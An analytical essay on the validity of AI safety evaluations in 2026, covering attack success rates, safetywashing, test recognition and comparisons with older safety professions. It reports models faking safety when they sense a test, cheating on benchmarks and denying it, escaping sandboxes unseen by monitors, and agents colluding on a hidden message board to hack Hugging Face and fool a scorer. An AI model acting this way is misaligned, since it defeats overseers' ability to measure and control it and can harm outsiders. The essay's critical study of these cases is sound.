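The table lists Wilensky's steps in their usual sequence, which AI evaluation has not followed exactly.

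| Step | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Full-time work | Complete. Companies, governments, non-profits and contractors all employ evaluators. |
| Training | Partial. Courses, fellowships and commercial certificates exist, but employers seldom require a certificate. |
| Associations | Early. Groups include an international association of algorithm auditors and the AI Evaluators Forum, but the UK has no professional body for assurance. |
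| Legal protection | Very limited. Illinois has set competence rules for the auditors it will require from 2028, and Singapore's accreditation is voluntary. |
| Code of ethics | In progress. The algorithm auditors' association has codes of conduct, and the UK consortium is writing a government-backed one. |

In the UK, the code is arriving before the professional body that would normally enforce it. The state also started the effort, whereas in Wilensky's account practitioners and their teachers do most of the campaigning. The UK government hopes that a recognised profession will help the assurance market grow from about £1 billion in 2024 to more than £18.8 billion by 2035. Officials are promoting the profession partly to create commercial demand, so the effects of professionalization and demand are hard to separate.

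Benchmark makers had settled on simple pass-or-fail scores, and developers had cut back their environmental reporting, before most of these schemes began, so formal credentials for AI evaluators can't have started either trend. They could still make such habits harder to change, particularly if a standard lists approved methods and clients refuse to pay for anything else. The UK's skills framework will be an early test, since its drafters must decide whether someone who knows how hospitals or courts work but can't run a benchmark can qualify as an AI assurance professional.

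## Tests of whether the measures track safety

A narrow definition of safety would do little harm if a model's scores on a few tests reliably showed how safe it was in other respects. Researchers have checked whether they do by recalculating published results, comparing safety scores with general ability, telling models they are being evaluated, and putting benchmark questions to a public product.

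### How the number of attempts changes an attack success rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that an attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that a model eventually fulfils, rather than the share of attempts its name suggests. Researchers differ in how many attempts they allow for each request.

If each attack attempt has a 1% chance of success, independently of the others, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. For a chance *p* and *K* attempts, the formula is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With 392 attempts, the chance is 98%. The same model could therefore have an attack success rate of 1%, 63% or 98%, depending on whether the rate is calculated for 1, 100 or 392 attempts.

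In a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, researchers reported success on 89% of requests for their own method and 31% for an established rival. But they generated 392 responses per request with their own method and judged the most promising one, while they generated only one with the rival. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft Research repeated part of the experiment. With one response per request, the success rate stayed near 20% under almost all the model settings they tried. Some settings looked much more dangerous than others only when the team counted the best of 49 responses.

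The number of attempts can reverse a ranking. For example, model A might give a harmful answer to any harmful request 2% of the time, while model B always fulfils 5% of harmful requests and never fulfils the rest. A would rank as safer if each request were tried once, but B would rank as safer if each were tried many times and a single harmful answer counted as a failure.

| Attempts per request | Model A | Model B |
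|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 100 | 87% | 5% |

Model B looks worse than the other model after one attempt and much better after ten. Which is safer depends on how persistent attackers are and how harmful the requests B fulfils are.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the contractor launched in December 2026, avoids some of this confusion by reporting its jailbreak results per attempt. Its figures also show that real attempts are far from independent. In a competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 red-teamers made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, anyone who made 1,260 would almost certainly have succeeded at least once. Only 26% of the participants did. Many probably gave up early, but skill must also vary a great deal, so the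 2.8% rate describes neither beginners nor experts well.

### How prompts and graders change it

Chouldechova and colleagues also examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks. Some asked for tips on adult dating apps or how adult websites' subscriptions work, and no reasonable reading of a company's policy would forbid a model to answer them. Of ten prompts about political activities, the researchers judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two acceptable. The comparison had reported success rates above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. On prompts like these, a model gets a worse safety score for answering an ordinary question.

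Graders' mistakes can make equally safe models appear to differ in safety. Suppose two models each give 100 responses, 50 of them harmful, and the grader judges 80 of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the grader catches 38 harmful responses and wrongly flags 8 harmless ones, so it labels 46% of the responses harmful. For the second, it catches 45 and wrongly flags 15, so it labels 60% harmful. In practice, one team found that its graders often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want researchers to report a grader's accuracy separately for each model.

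A success rate also omits severity, as do most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed. To address this, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed in November 2026 to grade each jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

Better grading would not settle what the rate is meant to represent. Chouldechova and colleagues observe that most jailbreak studies treat safety as refusal to comply with harmful prompts. On 1 December, Artificial Analysis, which tests and ranks AI models, introduced a "Safety Index" in *Toward a safer future* (2026). The index measures how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Artificial Analysis calls it a first step, but has given a narrow measure a broad name and offers it to people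 choosing a model. This is fairly direct evidence that measurement changes what people count as safety, at least in public rankings.

### Do safety benchmarks measure general ability?

A safety score could also rise simply because models are getting better at everything. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, most of them at the Center for AI Safety, tested this on models of the time.

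The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relationship, and −100% means the reverse order. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

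| Benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| BBQ Disambiguated | Bias, when the text contains the answer | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Bias in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Bias, when the text doesn't contain the answer | −37.3% |
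| MACHIAVELLI | Ethical behaviour in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

A company could improve its results on the first four benchmarks by training a larger model and present that as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues call this "safetywashing". Their example is Google DeepMind, which had reported BBQ Disambiguated as a safety measure, although the benchmark's makers included those questions only for comparison with the ambiguous ones. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy. The study is therefore strong evidence against using one safety score as a substitute for another, since a larger model could score better on truthfulness while flattering its users more.

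A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful. A model that repeats fewer medical myths may harm fewer people, even if it improved only because it is larger. Ren, Basart and colleagues define safety research by goals separable from general progress, which helps a funder decide what needs extra money. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's later definition, based on the aim of reducing harm, has no such restriction, so the two definitions would lead people to different conclusions about the same benchmark. Ren, Basart and colleagues also acknowledge that a low correlation is not evidence about a benchmark's quality.

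The exact correlations are now mainly of historical interest because much more capable models have replaced the ones in the study. Later experiments have added another reason a stronger model might get a better safety score without being safer.

### Models that appear to recognise a test

While running a routine safety test, researchers at Fudan University noticed that a model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being evaluated, and then behaved more cautiously. In *Evaluation Faking*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) investigated this with 17 models and two sets of harmful requests. In one condition they gave the model no hint about its situation, and in another they told it that it was in a formal evaluation, how they would score it and what the consequences might be. A second AI model checked the written reasoning for signs that the first had recognised a test. It was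 right in 95% of the 400 cases the researchers used to check it.

The table gives some of the results for requests combined with a simple jailbreak.

| Model | Safe responses: no hint | Safe responses: told of the test | Test recognised: no hint | Test recognised: told of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 50% | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 78% | 0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55% | 100% | 3% | 94% |
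| DeepSeek-R1 | 1% | 34% | 6% | 80% |
| QwQ-32B | 9% | 40% | 12% | 43% |

The smallest model hardly reacted, but some of the larger ones became far safer. The researchers did not tell the models to behave differently, though describing a safety evaluation may itself prompt caution. Without any hint, references to a test appeared in each model's reasoning in at most 12% of cases. The experiment is therefore better evidence that recognizing a test can distort a score than that it usually does.

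Less explicit clues also had an effect. When Fan and colleagues gave Mistral Large a record of its five most recent test questions, its share of safe responses rose from 6% to 92%. The share was still 72% when they added a false statement that no evaluation was taking place. However, recognising a test didn't always change behaviour. In one condition, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning mentioned a test 55% of the time, yet only 2% of its responses were safe.

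Espeland and Sauder's idea of reactivity concerns people and organisations, such as a developer that trains its model to do well on a published benchmark. Evaluators can guard against this by keeping their questions secret. Secrecy helps less if a model responds to the general look of a test, because evaluators then also have to make the questions resemble ordinary use.

### The same questions in a product people use

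Most evaluators send their questions through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. The public mostly uses a website or app, where the company adds its own instructions, filters and tools. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues compared the two for ChatGPT in an August 2026 audit, *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They took 401 questions from BBQ and SafetyBench, a benchmark with seven categories of safety question. They put each question to the same version of the model three times through the API and three times through the website, both with and without web search, and collected 4,812 responses.

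| Benchmark | API, no search | Website, no search | API, with search | Website, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 81.9% correct | 79.1% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench | 88.5% correct | 85.9% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Without search, the API was slightly more accurate than the website on both benchmarks. Search reduced accuracy in every case, and on SafetyBench it lowered the API's score enough to put the website ahead. The drop on BBQ is hard to interpret because Encarnación and colleagues sampled the questions by type of bias, and the safetywashing study suggests that BBQ's ambiguous and disambiguated questions measure different things. The model may have relied more on stereotypes, read less carefully, or both.

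The API and the website differed more in their individual answers and sources than in their accuracy. Depending on the condition, the three answers to the same question did not agree in 6% to 21% of cases. Answers from the API and the website differed from each other more often than repeated answers from either one did, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap. When both searched the web, only about 4% of the pages they cited for a question were the same. An API benchmark score was a reasonable rough guide to how often the website chose the right answer, but a poor guide to the sources a user would see.

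The model refused only six times, on four questions, and it refused three of those in just one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a safeguard is useless if a user can get round it by asking again. In principle, asking repeatedly does raise the chance of getting an answer, but six refusals on multiple-choice questions about bias are little evidence about requests for help with weapons. The audit also covers only one product, used without logging in and for one question at a time, so it can't show what happens in long conversations.

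### Evaluators on the limits of their measures

Some of the clearest warnings come from evaluators. METR is known for estimating a model's "time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Cotra, who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (March 2026) that the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was so wide because the model could already do nearly all of METR's tasks.

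Harder tasks are expensive to create. The forum post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and easily cost more than a million dollars. Equal proportional increases in AI time horizons can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are about as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

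METR has since added longer tasks. The title of its November 2026 update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), begins *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and ends "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also tried tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A long time horizon on tasks with checkable answers is thus weak evidence of how well models do work that needs judgement, including much of an evaluator's job.

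Cheating can distort capability scores too. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), from the security firm Dreadnode, reports that 22 models passed an average of 41.5% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, but only 26.1% without cheating (for example, looking up a published solution). Earlier audits had found far less cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the UK institute tested on hacking tasks cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. An evaluator who recorded only the pass rate would overestimate the models' hacking skill and miss the evidence of dishonesty.

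The UK institute is also worried about monitoring, which matters when tests before release fail to predict what a model will do. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the institute reported that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

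凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, states that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any steps, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Models the institute had tested earlier could solve only problems that would take about 6 minutes. This ability also affects research on test recognition, because Fan and colleagues' method depends on a model writing down its suspicion that it is being tested.

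In another experiment, the institute had models try to escape simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a model can reach. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of attempts by a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without alerting a monitor that saw only the model's actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Counting those runs as failures lowers the figure to about 16%. The higher number is more useful for judging the monitor, and the lower one for judging how often this version of the model would escape unnoticed when told to. The institute had switched off the model's safeguards, so neither number describes the released product.

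### A comparison within fixed scenarios

One of the 17 benchmarks in Gray Swan's tracker measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that every model faces the same 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Because both models faced the same scenarios, a gap that large is good evidence that they behave differently in situations like these.

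Smaller gaps are harder to interpret. The score is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would get 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in every scenario. The first fault might be easy for a developer to fix, while the second would be harder to predict. The seven models with the lowest rates are also all from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable models. Calculating the correlation between cheating rates and capability, as in the safetywashing study, would help to show whether the ranking reflects work on honesty rather than general capability.

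The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, draws a wider conclusion from the score. There is some support for this. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions research by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But that finding concerns what training can do to a model, and doesn't show how much more dangerous a model with a score of 8% is than one with 4%.

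The tracker as a whole suggests that evaluators care about more than weapons and hacking. Gray Swan sorts its tests into nine risk areas, including bias, data protection, manipulation and how AI systems treat their users. None of the nine is devoted to environmental impact or the treatment of data workers.

### What testing has exposed and improved

Defenders of evaluation can reply that imperfect tests have found real failures. In July 2026 FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), two models' safeguards held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300. An attacker's cost is easier to understand than a success rate. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard using only defences that other developers already use, so companies with weaker safeguards can't easily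 say that better protection is impossible.

The US Government Accountability Office covertly tested four finished products, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in spring 2026 and got a feasible attack plan from each in under 12 hours, according to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026). The auditors gave each product only one of two scenarios, so the results can't be used to rank them. A single success is still enough to prove that a safeguard can fail. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same point about red teaming in general, and direct their criticism at comparisons between rates.

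The best-documented improvement is in the UK institute's procedures. Stokel-Walker reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (August 2026) that agents in one of the institute's evaluations had taken unauthorised actions online. The institute had given them internet access so that they would have a real attacker's tools, and in a few runs they acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests, restricted internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs evaluations. It explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing by 1 October. Staff learned of the problem from what the agents did during the test, which a score for hacking ability would not have recorded.

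Developers don't always act on what testers find. When FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026, attacks that needed little skill succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that one publicly available jailbreak written for the previous version still worked unchanged.

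## Comparisons with older safety professions and recent AI cases

A test result improves safety only if someone acts on it. Workplace safety staff have faced this problem for much longer than AI evaluators have, and researchers have studied how those staff spend their time.

### Safety work and the safety of work

*Safety work versus the safety of work* (Rae and Provan, 2019) distinguishes "safety work" from the "safety of work". Safety work is any activity whose main purpose is to manage safety, such as a risk assessment or an audit. The safety of work is the prevention of injury. Rae and Provan argue that evidence of safety work takes the place of evidence of the safety of work, because prevention is extremely hard to measure. For example, nobody can count the injuries an audit prevented, but the file it produced can be used as evidence instead.

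In *Should we regulate the safety of work or the work of safety?*, a talk to Australian workplace inspectors, Provan and Rae (2020) explained that most safety work protects people only through a chain of steps. For example, a written method for doing a job helps if workers read it and then do the job differently. Rae said there was very little specific evidence linking safety work to safer work, although he had no doubt that some safety work makes a big difference.

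Organisations also do safety work to satisfy clients and inspectors, to show themselves that they care, and to supply their management systems with data. None of these reasons depends on fewer people getting hurt, so safety work can keep growing while the number of injuries stays the same. Provan came across a 26-page method statement for spraying weeds with non-toxic weedkiller. In *Safety clutter and what to do about it* (2020), he warns that surplus procedures can even increase risk by giving workers a negative attitude to safety.

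Rae and Provan are less critical of safety work than Power was of auditing. They think an organisation that did no safety work couldn't convince outsiders that it was doing enough, and so couldn't operate.

In AI, benchmarks, red-team exercises and safety reports count as safety work. Suppose a developer runs 10 evaluations on one model and 30 on the next. If the extra 20 don't change the training, the filters or the release date, the developer has done three times as much safety work without making its users safer. Researchers with access to a company's records could check whether this happens by tracing each evaluation to the decisions it affected. The comparison with older safety professions is a little unfair to evaluators, because a developer can act quickly on a jailbreak that a red-teamer finds.

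Inspectors also struggle to see ordinary work. Provan and Rae described roadside crews who maintain water systems. Even the company's own staff have to phone the supervisor to find a crew, so the crew knows when someone is coming. AI evaluators have a similar problem with models that behave more cautiously when they recognise a test.

Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019), in *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, found that safety professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others, and social activities that affirm the importance of safety. The professionals struggled to get physical changes made in their organisations. They often couldn't state an objective for their tasks, and line managers' goals took priority over their advice.

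People in an established safety occupation can therefore spend much of their time on work that doesn't deal directly with hazards. But their weak position within their organisations probably explains this at least as well as a preference for measurable tasks does. The study also can't show what they would have done with more or fewer credentials.

### Penetration testers and their certificates

Penetration testers, who attack clients' computer systems with permission, are a closer match for AI evaluators. CREST and other bodies examine individual testers and accredit firms, and the payment-card industry's security standard requires regular penetration tests. Penetration testing already has much of the professional structure that AI evaluators are now building.

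Certified testers have demonstrated certain skills, but there is little good evidence on whether their clients suffer fewer break-ins. A fair comparison would need complete records of later breaches at similar companies that did and didn't use certified testers. Companies don't discover every breach, and they have reasons not to disclose the ones they find. Those that hire certified testers may also be more careful in general, which would make certification look more useful than it is. Or they may be more attractive targets, which would make it look less useful.

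Even a very good security tester can protect only what the client agrees to have tested. Suppose a tester finds five flaws in an online shop and the owner fixes them all. An attacker then phones the help desk and persuades an employee to reset a password. The tester did the job properly, but the contract didn't cover the help desk. A broader contract might have prevented the break-in, but a harder exam for testers wouldn't have.

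However, certification hasn't confined security testers to a fixed list of targets. They also test buildings and employees, and CREST's standard for AI covers much more than the model. This suggests that certification doesn't inevitably narrow testers' work, though it doesn't show whether certification helped broaden it.

### What system-safety researchers find missing

System safety is an engineering tradition that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who use it and the organisation that runs it. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies this approach to the International AI Safety Report, a survey of risks from general-purpose AI by 96 experts. That report defines a system as AI models combined with components such as filters and user interfaces, which leaves out the users. It defines safety mainly as avoiding harmful outputs.

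Dobbe objects that this confuses safety with reliability. A highly accurate facial recognition system is reliable, but someone can use it to persecute a minority. By contrast, AI weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong without endangering passengers, because crews get updated measurements and are trained for sudden weather changes. Reliability is therefore neither enough for safety nor always necessary. Evaluators can test a model's reliability without knowing where or how people will use it, but Dobbe thinks claims about its safety are meaningless until someone specifies this.

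He concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron. For many safety-critical uses, he would prefer simpler models or no AI at all. This advice is practical for a hospital choosing software, but less helpful to the developer of a chatbot that people already use for almost everything, because the developer still has to decide what to test.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) compare AI development with the history of industrial disasters and identify six lessons that they think AI organisations have failed to learn. The title refers to *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and to AUC, a common measure of a model's performance.

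| Lesson | An earlier failure | What Kroll and colleagues see in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations underestimate risk | NASA's space shuttle *Challenger*, where teams lost track of the safe launch temperature | People treat benchmark results as safety |
| Incentives can work against caution | Boeing's 737 MAX airliner | Safety reviewers can't veto a release |
| Constant rush uses up safety margins | USS *Scorpion*, a submarine lost after the US Navy cut safety work from its overhaul | Rapid product cycles and talk of an "AI race" |
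| Bad news doesn't reach decision-makers | Silicon Valley Bank | Companies sideline research on harms |
| Safe components don't guarantee a safe system | Chernobyl | Developers rely on filters and certified models |
| Blame falls on operators | An Uber self-driving car that killed someone in 2018 | Companies make users responsible for catching errors |

For evaluators, the most serious of these problems is that they lack the authority to stop work. Before the *Challenger* disaster, a few engineers warned repeatedly that launching in the cold was dangerous, but they could not stop managers at NASA and its contractor from going ahead. Kroll and colleagues ask what use a red-team audit is if a company's leaders routinely release products that fail it. Appointing an official critic may not help much either. In experiments, a devil's advocate has limited influence when the group thinks the dissent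 is just part of the procedure.

Kroll and colleagues find a better model inside the technology industry. Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, agree on an "error budget" with managers in advance. If a service may be unavailable 0.1% of the time, its budget for a 30-day month is about 43 minutes. Once those minutes are used up, the team may have to delay new features. Executives can often override the rule, but the process is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review.

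This is a good argument for measurement, because a number can give safety staff power if leaders have agreed beforehand how they will act on it. The capability thresholds that Gekker and colleagues recommend could work the same way. But an unavailable service costs the company money, so its leaders have a financial reason to respect the budget. They may be less willing to delay a product whose harms fall on other people.

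Organisational culture also affects what people do with a bad result. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would damage its bond holdings. They responded by changing core assumptions in the risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales set off the run that destroyed the bank. The test had found the problem, so a better test would not necessarily have saved the bank. A safety culture would be hard for an evaluator to score, and Kroll and colleagues warn that managers can't install one as if it were software.

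The third major gap is interactions between components. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem on the 737 MAX had performed well in a military tanker. On the airliner it differed in important ways that pilots didn't know about, and fatal crashes followed. An AI company makes a similar mistake if it tests a model as a chatbot and assumes the results still apply when the model can send emails and spend money.

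Kroll and colleagues say technical fixes remain popular partly because they are easier to evaluate with numbers. Their claim is close to the thesis that measurability narrows AI safety, but they support it with argument and historical examples, not a comparison of AI organisations over time. They also want systems safety experts to have more authority, so they too are competing for jurisdiction. They reject research framed around hypothetical future AI, so their version of the field would be broader in some respects and narrower in others.

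### Whether AI is too different for the comparison

One objection to these comparisons is that AI's hazards are unlike those of aircraft or chemical plants, so the old lessons don't apply. Kroll and colleagues say that writers including Bostrom and Yudkowsky assume AI needs an entirely new approach to safety. They reply that people have often found complex software surprising, and that surprising behaviour in a system nobody fully understands isn't evidence of a new kind of ability. Dobbe concedes more to the objection, accepting that general-purpose AI has an unusually wide range of uses, that its developers don't understand how it works, and that it can act with more autonomy than earlier software.

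The objection has some force. Some AI models behave better when they are being watched, a problem that valve inspectors don't face. Aircraft designs stay in service for decades, which gives investigators time to learn from accidents, but AI companies can replace a model within months. People worried about human extinction will add that engineers couldn't learn from a disaster that killed everyone.

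These are good reasons not to copy another industry's methods unchanged. For example, an estimate of how often a part fails at random is little help in assessing a model that looks for ways around its restrictions. But someone still needs the authority to halt a dangerous project, and staff need to be able to report bad news. Both may matter more when the technology can evade controls.

### An evaluation that became an accident

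In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, broke into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat. About 700 of them joined the attack. The motive they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could trick it.

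The danger came from the evaluation itself. OpenAI had given capable agents hacking tasks and a score to pursue, and the agent that started the message board had decided that it couldn't solve its task legitimately. The agents were in separate sandboxes but still managed to communicate. Anyone who checked the sandboxes one at a time could have missed this interaction between agents, which is the kind of problem that system-safety researchers worry about.

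One incident is enough to show that a bad evaluation can do worse than waste time, but not how often evaluations endanger outsiders. The UK institute's agents also took unauthorised actions online during a test, so the problem isn't unique to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies. Calculating a rate would also require knowing how many tasks the companies' agents had carried out without trouble.

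METR is best known for measuring what models can do, but here its staff investigated an accident. Two METR employees and Greenblatt, from the non-profit Redwood Research, spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the full report that Greenblatt summarised. They received about 1,300 records of agents' activity, including their reasoning, and took no payment. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

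METR now wants AI companies to log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers. According to METR, its president submitted written testimony on this to the US Senate in September. The accident therefore broadened what these evaluators do, contrary to the prediction that professional evaluators will keep to their established tests. It also gave them grounds to claim authority over a new area of work, as Gieryn's theory would predict.

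Under an agreement with OpenAI, however, the investigation covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that the compromise of its own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but these events were also outside the investigation's scope.

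A system-safety investigator would probably begin with the excluded questions, such as who at OpenAI knew about the message boards and who could have stopped the evaluation. Greenblatt says the agreement set the limits, so the exclusions are better evidence that evaluators depend on companies for access than that they aren't interested in organisations. American air-accident investigators can demand evidence by law, but METR and Redwood needed OpenAI's cooperation.

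Evaluators' own habits may still have some influence. The Decoder reports that METR's proposed investigations would focus on the "motives" behind agents' misbehaviour and how training and deployment conditions produced them. That could explain why the agents cheated without explaining why the company still had unauthorised message boards in July. Greenblatt calls OpenAI's cooperation an excellent precedent, which is fair for access to the agents' reasoning, but a precedent for investigating the company would need a wider remit.

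### The resignation of David Robinson

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He resigned after three and a half years at the company and explained why in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI relies on trial and error, which the company calls "iterative deployment". He thought this approach guaranteed periodic failures, and that they were getting bigger as AI became more capable.

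Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, and blamed the rush from one launch to the next. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where slow planning and several layers of protection keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

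OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. It also said it was keeping its models from becoming more capable than it could safely manage. The first three measures could make another incident like July's less likely, but they don't address a complaint about culture. The last could address it, if it means that the company will slow down when its safety staff ask it to.

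There is some evidence that it will. Constantin reports that in the same week, OpenAI shelved a launch of its Astra model because the model had failed the company's safety tests. At least on that occasion, an evaluation had the power to stop a release, which Kroll and colleagues say safety reviews lack. Neither one cancelled launch nor one resignation proves how careful OpenAI is in general.

Robinson was well placed to judge, since his job was to explain the company's safety measures to the public. But he saw only part of a large organisation, and employees who like their company's culture rarely resign and write about it. Others have made similar complaints. According to The Next Web, Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the safety of future AI, wrote when he left OpenAI in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved that team, and disbanded its successor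 in February 2026. These earlier events make it less likely that Robinson's criticism was only a personal grievance, though they all happened at the same company.

Robinson's resignation illustrates Rae and Provan's distinction well. OpenAI published a dozen safety reports, yet Robinson, who led the writing of them, came to believe that the company wasn't taking enough care. This doesn't show that the reports made OpenAI less careful, or that evaluators had persuaded anyone there that passing tests was enough. Robinson blamed speed, and the company might have been more reckless if it hadn't had to publish anything. OpenAI's internal records of near misses and delayed launches would be better evidence than his essay or the company's reply.
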